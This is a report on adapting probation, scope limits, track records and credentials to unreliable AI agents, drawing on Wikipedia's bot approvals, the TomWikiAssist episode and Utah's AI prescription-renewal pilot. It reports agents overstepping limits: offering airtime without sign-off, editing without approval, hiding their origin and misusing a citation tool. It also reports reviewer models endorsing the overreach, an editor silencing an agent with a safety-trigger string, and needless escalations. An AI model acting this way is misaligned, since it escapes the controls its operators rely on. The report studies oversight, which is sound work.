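# Probation, restricted duties, track records and credentials for unreliable AI agents

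## What probation, restriction, reassignment, records and credentials do for an employer

Organizations have five common ways to get useful work from people who are not fully reliable. They hire on probation, restrict what a worker may do, reassign work that somebody does badly, keep records of past performance, and ask for credentials from outside examiners. Companies and public bodies now apply versions of these methods to AI agents, which are computer programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, running code or renewing a prescription. Organizations developed the methods for human workers, who remember a reprimand, want to keep their jobs and can only be in one place. A program may have none of these traits, so a method that works on a person may have no effect on an agent, or may work even better.

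### Models, agents and the organizations behind them

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, usually after learning from a lot of data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of larger AI systems. The comparison is apt because a model alone cannot file a form or email anybody. Engineers make an agent by wrapping the model in software that turns its output into actions and feeds the results back to it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes what happened and repeats. They use "plans" to mean only that the agent produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it.

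Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an employee asking an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses an expense category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. Handing a case to a human instead of deciding it is called escalation.

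The employee's company is the operator in this story, the organization that puts the agent to work and is responsible for it. Anthropic is the developer, the company that makes the model or the agent. The agent's permissions determine which tools, accounts and data it can technically use. In Anthropic's products, a user can always allow an action, require approval for it or block it, so an agent might read a calendar freely but ask before sending an invitation. The agent's configuration is its model version, instructions, tools and permissions, and a change to any of them can change how the agent behaves. A deployment is one agent working in one setting for one operator.

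### Right most of the time

In this report, an unreliable worker is one that is usually right but is wrong at times that are hard to predict. An example is a bookkeeper who enters several hundred invoices a month correctly but twice a year pays a supplier double. A bookkeeper who got every foreign invoice wrong would be easier to employ, because the employer could give those invoices to someone else.

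*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on a simulated working day at a company where other AI agents play their colleagues. In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to revise the schedule and keep the other departments informed, but it may not offer the show's advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. The strongest agent tested, which runs on OpenAI's Astra 6.2 model, did this task three times. It did everything right once. The other two times, it offered the advertiser airtime without approval, and in one of those runs it then tried to withdraw the offer.

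Across the benchmark, that agent solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% every time. So it failed 16% of the tasks on all three runs and had mixed results on 34%. If its failures had been spread evenly over all the tasks, an agent with its single-run success rate of 68.2% would have passed about 32% of them three times in a row (0.682³) and about 97% at least once. Its failures cluster, so some of the unreliability comes from particular tasks, like the foreign invoices, and an operator who finds those tasks can give them to someone else. The 34% is harder to deal with because the agent can do those tasks but doesn't do them consistently.

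In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into consistency (the same result on repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when conditions or wording change), predictability (being able to tell when failure is likely) and safety (limited harm when the agent fails). They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes half the time scores 0. The television agent, with one good day in three, would score about 0.11. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, they found that reliability improved a little while accuracy improved a lot. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person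 reviews its work, and still be unacceptable working alone.

The choice of which agent to employ can depend on the same distinction. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents five times on each task, in software unfamiliar to them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, and Opus for only 9. An operator who can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Opus, while one who must use the first attempt would prefer Astra.

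Barres and colleagues also had professionals do the agents' job, and the average agent did about as well as they did at keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly. The professionals were at a disadvantage because they didn't know the company and had to work on a clock running eight times too fast. But agents' errors can follow a different pattern from people's. Reid and colleagues note that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes in the wording of an instruction and misstate their own confidence. A manager's sense of which employee is about to make a mistake may be little help with these errors.

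### The five remedies

Probation is a trial period in which the employer checks work closely and withholds full authority until the worker meets a standard. A new accounts clerk might spend six months preparing payments that a supervisor releases. The US federal civil service has required a probationary period since 1883, and its experience shows how easily enforcement becomes lax. In the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *The Probationary Period* (2005), 43% of supervisors reported that at least one of their probationers over the past three years had performed poorly, but agencies removed only 1.6% of workers in their first year. More than half of the supervisors who would not have chosen their probationer again still expected to keep that person. Appointments became final automatically at the end of the year, so a worker passed if the agency did nothing. Under an executive order of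 April 2025, a probationer instead leaves unless the agency certifies in writing that continued employment would benefit the service (Ezell, 2025, *Initial Guidance on President Trump's Executive Order Strengthening Probationary Periods*). First-time supervisors also serve a probation for the new role, whatever their record in the old one.

Scope restriction limits the tasks, places or conditions in which a worker may act. For example, a shop assistant may give refunds up to $50 and must call the manager for anything larger. Such a limit can be a rule or a lock. A rule works only if the assistant knows it, remembers it and chooses to follow it, whereas a till that cannot issue larger refunds limits everybody who uses it. The television agent had only a rule. The advertiser's contract, with the relevant terms, was in its files, but nothing stopped the email from going out. Locks are easy to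 build in software, and *AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for judging how mature an agent system is, includes least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its present task needs.

An employer who reassigns work moves it away from someone who does it badly. A delivery company might move a driver who quarrels with customers from home deliveries to runs between depots. The driver keeps a job and the customers get someone else, without anyone having to change the driver's temper. Reassignment requires another position for the worker and someone else to do the work. U.S. federal agencies often lack the other position. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Improving Federal Leadership Through Better Probationary Practices* reports that the barriers agencies cited most often to acting against weak new managers were the unwillingness of the managers' superiors to act and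 a shortage of other positions for the managers.

A track record is the history of a worker's past results, such as reports from a builder's former customers or ratings on a freelancing website. Employers use it to predict future results because they cannot see skill directly. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a market for AI freelancers with this problem. Each freelancer has a reputation score, which is updated much as a sensible employer would revise an opinion. A newcomer starts near the average for the type of work, each finished job moves the score toward the quality delivered, and older jobs count for less. In one simulation, each new job cut the weight of earlier evidence to 85% of what it had been, so a job ten jobs back counted about a fifth as much as the latest. Using a track record this way assumes that the worker who earned it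 will also do the next job.

A credential is a third party's certification that a worker met a standard when examined. A café owner who knows nothing about wiring hires a licensed electrician and relies on the examiner's judgment instead of her own. She does not have to test every applicant, and the license helps a newcomer who has no customers to vouch for him. The weakness of a credential is that it reflects one performance under examination conditions, perhaps years ago.

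### Four jobs a remedy can do

An employer may want a remedy to reveal how good the worker is, give the worker a reason to behave well, limit the damage of a mistake, or correct the fault itself. These purposes are easy to confuse because probation serves all of them to some degree. But a remedy can limit damage without correcting the fault. The assistant with the $50 refund limit may judge refunds as badly as ever, even though the shop loses less. For a human worker, the remedies serve these purposes roughly as follows.

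| Remedy | Reveals quality | Gives a reason to behave | Limits damage | Corrects the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | Yes | Yes, while the job is at stake | Yes, while someone checks the work | Often, through training |
| Scope restriction | Little | Some, if good work lifts the limit | Yes | No |
| Reassignment | No | Some, if the move is unwelcome | Yes, in the old job | Rarely |
| Track record | Yes | Yes, if future employers see it | Only by steering work elsewhere | Only as feedback |
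| Credential | Yes, as of the examination | Yes, if the examiner can withdraw it | Only by keeping the unqualified out | Partly, through study |

Employers put effort into correcting problems. According to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, slightly more than half of the federal supervisors who reported problems with probationers had provided extra on-the-job training, and 9% had issued a reprimand.

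These measures can give a worker a reason to behave when the worker has something to lose. Of the functions they serve for an employer, this is the one scholars most directly dispute applying to software. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of reputation in markets for AI agents, describes an economic choice in which an agent with a good name can either preserve it for the business it will bring or cheat now for an immediate gain. A good name gives less reason to behave if whoever controls the agent can drop it and start again under a new one.

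Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that performance pay relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that it addresses the wrong problem, because these agents fall short in competence, not motivation. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *How to Count AIs*. They argue that AI agents pursue goals, so a competent agent will avoid conduct if the penalty for it would, on balance, set those goals back. The agent need not be conscious for this to work, but the authorities must be able to tell agents apart, because penalizing the wrong one has no deterrent effect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models how agents behave when their tenure is at stake, without claiming that they want to keep it.

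The television case looks more like Kolt's problem. Barres and colleagues showed the two bad days to five models, without the task's list of checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. The models answered yes in all 30 readings, and in 19 they described the unapproved offer and endorsed it. One reasoned that the slot was the programming director's to schedule. A threat of dismissal does little to correct a worker who has sincerely misread whose decision it is, and a reviewer who misreads it the same way won't catch the mistake.

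### How software workers differ from human ones

Some designers copy personnel practice almost whole. The system in *From Skills to Talent* (2026) reviews its agents every three projects, puts an agent on an improvement plan after three failed reviews in a row, and removes it after one more. Managers dispute whether to treat agents like new employees at all, and Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, cite research in which people caught 18% fewer errors in work attributed to an "AI employee" than in work attributed to a chatbot. Agents differ from employees in at least these respects:

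- An agent may keep no memory between tasks. Memory is a module that engineers add, and without it yesterday's correction is gone unless somebody writes it into the instructions or files.
- An agent has no career to lose. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, compare firms with agent systems and find a designer's reward function where the firm has, among other things, a contract.
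- An agent can run in many copies at once, all with the same faults. The copies need not slip on the same occasion: Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, found that when two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.
- A developer or operator can replace an agent overnight under the same name. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an agent's capabilities and behavior can change while its identity and standing credentials do not.
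- An operator can check an agent far more often than a person. Jiang and Colditz logged every action of 200 agents over 3,600 tasks and scored the logs by fixed rules, a degree of scrutiny that few employees would put up with.

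## Wikipedia's approval system for bots

For more than twenty years, volunteers on the English-language Wikipedia have supervised bots, which are programs that edit pages without a person deciding on each edit. Bots made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions in 2014, according to a figure cited in *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016). Most bots are simple scripts that fix links, archive old discussions or undo vandalism. Even so, the volunteers put them on probation, limit them to named tasks, keep a public archive of every application and withdraw approval when things go wrong.

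### From request to approval

Under Wikipedia's bot policy (May 2024 version), the person who operates a bot must be an editor in good standing with experience in the kind of work the bot would do. The operator files a public request that describes the task precisely, gives the bot's schedule and editing rate, and links to discussions in which other editors agreed they wanted the task done.

The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers that has existed in some form since 2004, decides on the request. Its members know programming and have run bots themselves. For a while, anybody with suitable experience could join. That experiment ended in February 2008, after a self-nominated member hurriedly approved a bot that broke the policy, according to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. Candidates now go through a week of public discussion before joining.

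A member of the group then usually authorizes a short trial and sets its limits. The operator watches the bot, reviews its edits and repairs its mistakes, and the bot has to run slowly enough for other people to check it too. If there are problems, the group can order a longer trial. Members use their judgment to decide whether the bot passes, because the policy has no numerical pass mark like the one Utah set for AI prescription renewals. They can also skip the trial for a simple, uncontroversial task, especially if they trust the operator.

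Trials can be very small. On the talk page for bot approval requests, *Bots/Requests for approval/Archive 5*, one editor complained that 50 edits or two days show only whether a bot works technically, not whether other editors want the work done. In this editor's experience, others took an interest only after an approved bot did something they disliked. On the bot policy's talk page, *Bot policy/Archive 22*, editors discussed a redraft that proposed a new procedure for reexamining approvals and a trial of about a month for tasks without wide acceptance. The 2024 policy includes the reexamination procedure and allows extended trials, but does not fix their length.

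Each approval covers one task. The bot edits from its own account, under a name that shows it is automated, and an editor who can grant user rights gives the account a "bot" flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes that volunteers patrol. So a bot that passes its trial gets less scrutiny afterward, much as an employee does after probation. Bots are usually limited to twenty edits a minute, but the group can explicitly allow more.

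A request from 2013 shows the scale of what the group can authorize. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes how Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikimedia's German chapter, applied on February 14 to have Addbot clean up links between language editions. Each article had carried a hidden list of links to its counterparts in other languages, and a new central database, Wikidata, had made those lists redundant. Shoreland proposed that Addbot check whether Wikidata already included the article, find the links stored there, and delete the same links from the article's text.

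The group discussed the request and approved a full-scale run within two days. Shoreland also obtained approval from other language editions and kept a public page showing where and when the bot would run. Between March 5 and 25, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia, about five a minute, and nobody raised a major objection. This was the 32nd task for which Shoreland had sought approval under that account. A long record may help an operator get a quick answer, but Shoreland still had to request approval for the new task.

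### Complaints, blocks and lost approval

As a condition of running a bot, Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to take responsibility for every edit it makes, repair any damage, and answer questions from other editors. An editor who notices a serious fault first looks for a stop button, which many operators put on the bot's page, and then contacts the operator. If that fails or the matter is urgent, any administrator (a volunteer with extra technical powers) can block the account to stop the damage before anyone has worked out what went wrong. Administrators can also block a bot that has no approval or goes beyond its approved task.

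Editors can challenge a bot's approval at a public noticeboard, where they can revoke it, remove the bot's flag or attach new conditions. Approval also lapses if both the bot and its operator are inactive for two years. The approvals group has no authority over the operators themselves, whose conduct goes through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures. Only an administrator may run a bot with administrator powers, and if the operator loses those powers over misconduct, the bot loses them at once.

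An editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving license, which lets people drive but not run anyone over. The comparison is slightly inexact because bot approval covers a particular task, not the operator. The operator's record matters informally, since trusted operators get faster treatment. The system has no reputation score like those in public registries for AI agents, and a refusal does not count against the next request, according to Wikipedia's *Not ready to be a bot operator*.

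A fault from July 2016 illustrates the duty to repair. CyberBot II had approval to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. Another bot, AnomieBOT, which had approval to repair broken references, restored the text. The two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. CyberBot II labeled its deletions "Rescuing 1 sources", the label its developer had written for the intended edit. According to Geiger and Halfaker, the developer disabled the bot soon after several editors complained, fixed the bug, restarted the bot and posted a short explanation of what had gone wrong.

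### The dispute over bot wars

Tsvetkova and colleagues thought fights like this were common. They examined every edit in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On average, a bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while a human editor reverted other humans about 3 times. Some exchanges between pairs of bots went on for years. The researchers attributed this to volunteers building bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other bot owners.

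Geiger and Halfaker repeated the work on seven language editions through 2016 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found 924,945 reverts between bots, 561,936 of them on articles. The median revert on an article came 62 days after the original edit, and in 93.9% of cases the other bot never responded. They then read individual cases to learn what the bots had been doing, wrote more than 60 text patterns to sort the rest by edit label, and checked random samples by hand.

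Most of the supposed fighting between bots was routine maintenance. When an editor renames an article, an older title may redirect to a page that is itself a redirect, and bots fix this by pointing the older title straight to the article. If someone later reverses the renaming, a bot has to change the redirect back, which counts as a revert. This happened in 2009 to a page on relations between Japan and the United States, as human editors changed their minds about the spacing around a dash. Work on such chains and on links between languages accounted for 95.8% of bots' reverts of each other on articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflict.

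Both men had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, and had edited Wikipedia for over ten years, so they had a stake in the question. But they published their data and code, and their reading of individual cases is hard to dismiss. Tsvetkova and colleagues also reported facts that fit the milder view: bots make far more edits than people, a smaller share of bot edits get reverted, and most of the clashes involved language links, a problem they believed had ended once Wikidata took over those links. They counted reverts correctly, but reverts are poor evidence of conflict.

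The approvals process missed some real conflicts. For two and a half years before anybody noticed, Mathbot wrote links in a long form and FrescoBot shortened them. The researchers describe the longest exchanges as 41 edits each way. Each bot did its approved task correctly, and a trial of one bot at a time is unlikely to expose a clash that appears only when a second bot visits the same page every month or two. Neither study measured how many mistakes went unnoticed, because an unnoticed mistake looks the same in the data as a good edit.

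### Agents that write

On November 24, 2025, Wikipedia's community adopted a guideline against using large language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). Large language models are AI models that produce text, and most current agents run on one.

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating articles. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that the account researched and wrote on subjects such as methods for supervising AI. Volunteers who check new articles recognized the style and flagged it on March 6. The agent then disclosed that it ran on Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, software that lets a model work by itself, and admitted that it had not applied for bot approval.

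*TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, describes two ways in which editors tried to stop an AI agent. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent went quiet. Another blocked the agent's account. Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, and some days later the editor who had imposed the block asked about the agent's purpose. The agent answered at length and named a person as its operator. This time the string had no effect, and an editor who looked through the agent's public code found signs that the operator had changed the code since the string was first used. The agent posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and lost access to the talk page as well. It then complained on a blog and on a social network for AI agents.

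The block kept working after the string stopped working because Wikipedia controls its own accounts, while the operator controls how the agent responds to text. But the block could keep the agent out only under that name. Editors also blocked a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which they reported on March 19. It had ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that disguised its origin.

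On March 20 the community tightened the rule. The new policy, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with a few exceptions. Editors may still use them to suggest improvements to their own writing and to translate articles from other language editions. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, told Adair that an agent working around the clock could cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one using a language model.

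The rule did not make agents announce themselves. On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Almost all were tests on pages that general readers do not see, according to the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Others looked more worrying. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. The Foundation found no theft of its information. It discovered the edits only after reports of similar conduct elsewhere led it to investigate, and it complained about the effort the investigation took.

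### Rules for scripts applied to agents

Editors disagreed over whether the old rules covered TomWikiAssist. Some thought the ban on "bot-like editing" was enough, while others objected that this ban is mainly about speed and volume, and an agent can edit at a human pace. The first group seems right that the rules covered it, since Wikipedia's bot policy defines a bot as something that runs without further human decisions after launch, and requires approval for any bot whose actions the site logs. But the second group identified a practical difficulty, because editors used to recognize unapproved bots by their speed, and a slow agent that writes plausibly can pass for a person.

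The trial would also reveal less about an agent. An agent that spoils 2% of its edits at random has a 36% chance of completing a 50-edit trial without an error (0.98⁵⁰), and would then make about 2,900 bad edits on a job the size of Addbot's. A script with a rare bug can also pass a short trial, as CyberBot II's case suggests, but its developer can run it again on the page where it failed, find the faulty line and confirm that the repair works. An agent may handle the same page correctly on the next run, which leaves its developer with nothing definite to repair. Trials for agents would need to be much longer and include repeated attempts at the same pages.

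Approval for a named task carries over better to AI agents, provided that the operator can name one. TomWikiAssist chose its own subjects, so its operator could hardly have told the approvals group precisely what it would do. The allowance for small changes is a bigger problem. A script's operator can adjust the code without a new request as long as the task stays the same, but switching an agent to a new model may change how it handles every page. The group would have to require a new application for each change of model.

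Wikipedia had already restricted the work for which agents are most useful. The policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, because nobody can foresee every case in which a correction would be wrong. It allows exceptions when the community agrees, and its example is a bot that undoes vandalism at an error rate the community accepts. Agents could qualify under this exception because it requires a known error rate rather than perfect predictability. The exception has a drawback even with established bots. Geiger and Halfaker note concerns about newcomers whose first contributions an anti-vandalism bot has undone.

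The operator's duty to answer complaints is harder to transfer. A bot's operator may not use the bot's account to reply to messages about it, so an editor with a complaint talks to a person. TomWikiAssist replied for itself and promised on its user page to take responsibility for checking its content. Volunteers ended up arguing with a program while they tried to work out who ran it. The name it gave them might have been wrong, and Wikipedia's privacy rules restrict the publication of editors' identities. The agents attributed to OpenAI had no registered operator to contact. The Foundation has asked AI companies to at least make their agents easy for website owners to identify.

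## Probation for AI prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions by answering an AI agent's questions instead of contacting a doctor. Doctronic, a health technology company, developed and operates the agent. Its agreement with the state puts the agent on probation. At first, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Later, physicians check every renewal after it has gone out, and eventually only a sample. Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, has a similar agreement that covers fewer drugs and sets numerical pass marks. The stakes are higher than in a bot's trial on Wikipedia, where an editor can undo a bad edit in seconds.

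### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can temporarily waive a rule for one company, but only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors.

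Doctronic's contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, all the parties signed it in October 2025. The division promises not to take action against Doctronic for letting its agent authorize renewals, which would normally require a professional license. A physician's name still goes on each renewal, but the division promises not to discipline anyone solely because that physician has never dealt with the patient. Doctronic is also exempt from some rules for remote medical care, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

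*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who thinks the state has in effect given a medical license to something that is not human. The office denies that its agreements license anybody. It is right about the legal form, because either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and a licensed doctor has more protection than that. But an agent that can send a prescription to a pharmacy is doing what medical licenses exist to control.

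The waiver covers only enforcement by the division. Privacy law and federal law still apply, and an injured patient can still sue. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and to the terms' cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now tells the public that companies in its program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

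### Which drugs, and when a doctor takes over

The signed agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, including cetirizine for allergies, atorvastatin for cholesterol and sertraline for depression. The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, which are legally restricted because people may abuse them. According to the office's memorandum, it also excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

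The last exclusion was applied loosely. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that the list includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which need blood tests to be used safely. The memorandum itself included a proposal to require a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug already on the list.

A renewal begins when the patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The agent checks that the name matches, reads the drug and dose, and looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. It then asks her what the drug is for, whether it works, whether she has side effects or allergies, what else she takes, and what has changed in her health. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy, marked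 as coming from an AI system. Medical Economics (2026) gives the price as $4. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

The agent must escalate a case to a physician when it falls outside the guidelines, is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. A newer prescription in Surescripts with a different dose is one such conflict. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can a pharmacist who doubts a renewal. But if the agent cannot read the label or match the name, no physician sees the case, and the patient gets an email address for technical support.

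Legion's agent handles a narrower range of cases than Doctronic's. According to a comparison of the two agreements by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it covers maintenance medications for psychiatric conditions, such as common antidepressants. It cannot renew benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), antipsychotics or any controlled substance. The agent must hand the patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. These triggers are easier to audit than Doctronic's, because a reviewer can check a transcript for a mention of pregnancy, while two physicians may disagree about whether a case was "complex".

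### From every case to a sample

The signed agreement with Doctronic divides the probation into three phases. In phase one, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, they review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the pharmacy receives it. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement originally set one count of 250 patients for all drugs together, although Medical Economics reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The state has since changed the rule. According to the office's FAQ, each group of medications now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group.

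The new rule is a better test. The original list has five drugs that prevent blood clots, including apixaban and rivaroxaban, whose main danger is bleeding. If patients had requested all 192 drugs equally often, 250 cases would have included only six or seven renewals from this class. An agent could have handled a third of those badly, about two cases, with little effect on the overall result. Under the new rule, the agent must handle 250 prescriptions for such drugs before it can renew them without prior review.

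The new rule also makes probation much longer. If the groups match the nine classes on the original list, phase one now covers 2,250 prescriptions. Counting prescriptions instead of patients shortens probation slightly, since one patient may renew several drugs and count more than once.

Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires a review of every renewal. The 10% figure fits only phase three.

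A group that reaches 250 leaves phase one only if the office approves the move, whereas the old federal probation ended automatically. Doctronic's signed agreement names things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the agent and how many renewals reach the pharmacy without a technical fault, but sets no required values for them. The office uses its own judgment to decide whether the agent has done well enough, much as Wikipedia's approvals group does with bots.

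### What Legion's pass marks prove

Physicians review each of Legion's first 250 requests beforehand, and their rate of agreement with the agent must exceed 98%. They review each of the next 1,000 afterward, and the rate must exceed 99%. After that, Legion moves to random monthly samples.

More than 98% of 250 means at least 246 agreements, so the agent can have at most four disagreements and still pass. If physicians would reject 3% of its decisions in the long run, they would reject an average of 7.5 in 250 cases, but the number varies by chance, and the agent would pass about 13% of the time. The second mark allows nine disagreements in 1,000. The table shows how often agents with different long-run rejection rates would pass, assuming that one case does not affect the next.

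| Decisions physicians would reject | Pass the first 250 | Pass the next 1,000 | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost never | Almost never |

The first test is weak by itself, since an agent that reviewers judge wrong 2% of the time, twice the acceptable rate, still passes 44% of the time. The two tests together are strong, because an agent is fairly sure of passing both only if reviewers judge it wrong well under 1% of the time.

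The strong test comes after the prescriptions have gone out. An agent that makes questionable decisions in 3% of cases, but passes the first phase by luck, would make its tenth questionable decision after about 333 more cases. At that point it can no longer pass, but any wrong approvals among the ten have already reached pharmacies. This may be tolerable for most antidepressant renewals, because the physician can phone the patient within days, but it would be less tolerable for a drug that can do serious harm with one dose.

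Neither test is much use for detecting rare disasters. If one renewal in 10,000 causes a serious injury, there is an 88% chance that the 1,250 reviewed cases will include no such injury (0.9999¹²⁵⁰). Even if none of those cases led to an injury, reviewers could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 400. To be as confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 cases without an injury.

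No hospital could prove this about a newly hired doctor either. But a doctor's blind spot endangers only her own patients, while the agent's exposes every patient who uses it. This is a reason to limit which drugs the agent can renew, as well as to test it. Keeping a dangerous drug off the list prevents rare injuries from that drug, even if no one has measured how rare they are.

### What the reviewers found

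In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information on the rest, which a second physician also reviewed. For 97% of all the recommendations, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate. The agent declined to renew in the other 28% of cases and escalated them. Physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

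The agent recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. The first physician hesitated over six or seven of these, and neither physician approved about two of them. The agent escalated the other 28, about nine of them needlessly. If both the hesitations and the needless escalations count as disagreements, the first physician agreed with the agent in about 85% of cases.

Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have fallen short of Legion's 98% standard. The comparison is a little unfair because Doctronic's drugs are far more varied and its agreement set no such threshold. But the 97% figure is also biased in the agent's favor, because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, which could raise the score but not lower it. Second reviewers would probably have objected to some of the other 91% of cases if they had examined them.

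Later figures, covering January to September, come from data that Doctronic reported to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the public radio station KUER published them on October 22. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the agent and there was a safety concern.

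Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26%, far below the 72% of cases in which the agent had recommended renewal. The two figures probably count different things. The 2,317 may include people who gave up, asked for a drug not on the list or failed the identity check before the agent reached a decision. If the 13 renewals were among those the agent completed, they make up at least 2.2% of that group, close to the 3% in the May results that neither physician approved.

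Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind the May results, and the company had an interest in ending the phase in which it paid a doctor to check every $4 renewal. The physicians were not necessarily biased, and they called nearly a third of the agent's escalations unnecessary. The state has since arranged an outside check, which Nonalgorithmic describes as a review by ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

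Phase two had not begun when Fierce Healthcare reported on the pilot, seven months after its launch. In July, according to Perrone, the company had expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but the new way of counting makes that harder. Fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months is at most 67 a month, and at that rate nine groups of 250 would take nearly three years, though common drugs would reach 250 sooner. The agreement runs for 12 months from October 2025, and the office can grant up to two one-year extensions. On December 1, 2026, Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running under an agreement, which suggests that the state extended it.

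At 67 renewals a month, a physician reviewing 10% of them in phase three would check only about seven. With so few reviews, it would take a long time to notice that the agent had got worse, even if it behaves the same way once review ends.

### How much agreement is worth

Utah mainly measures quality by how often physicians agree with the agent. This is convenient because there is seldom a quick way to tell whether a renewal was right. For example, a patient who should have stopped a drug may take it for another 90 days without visible harm.

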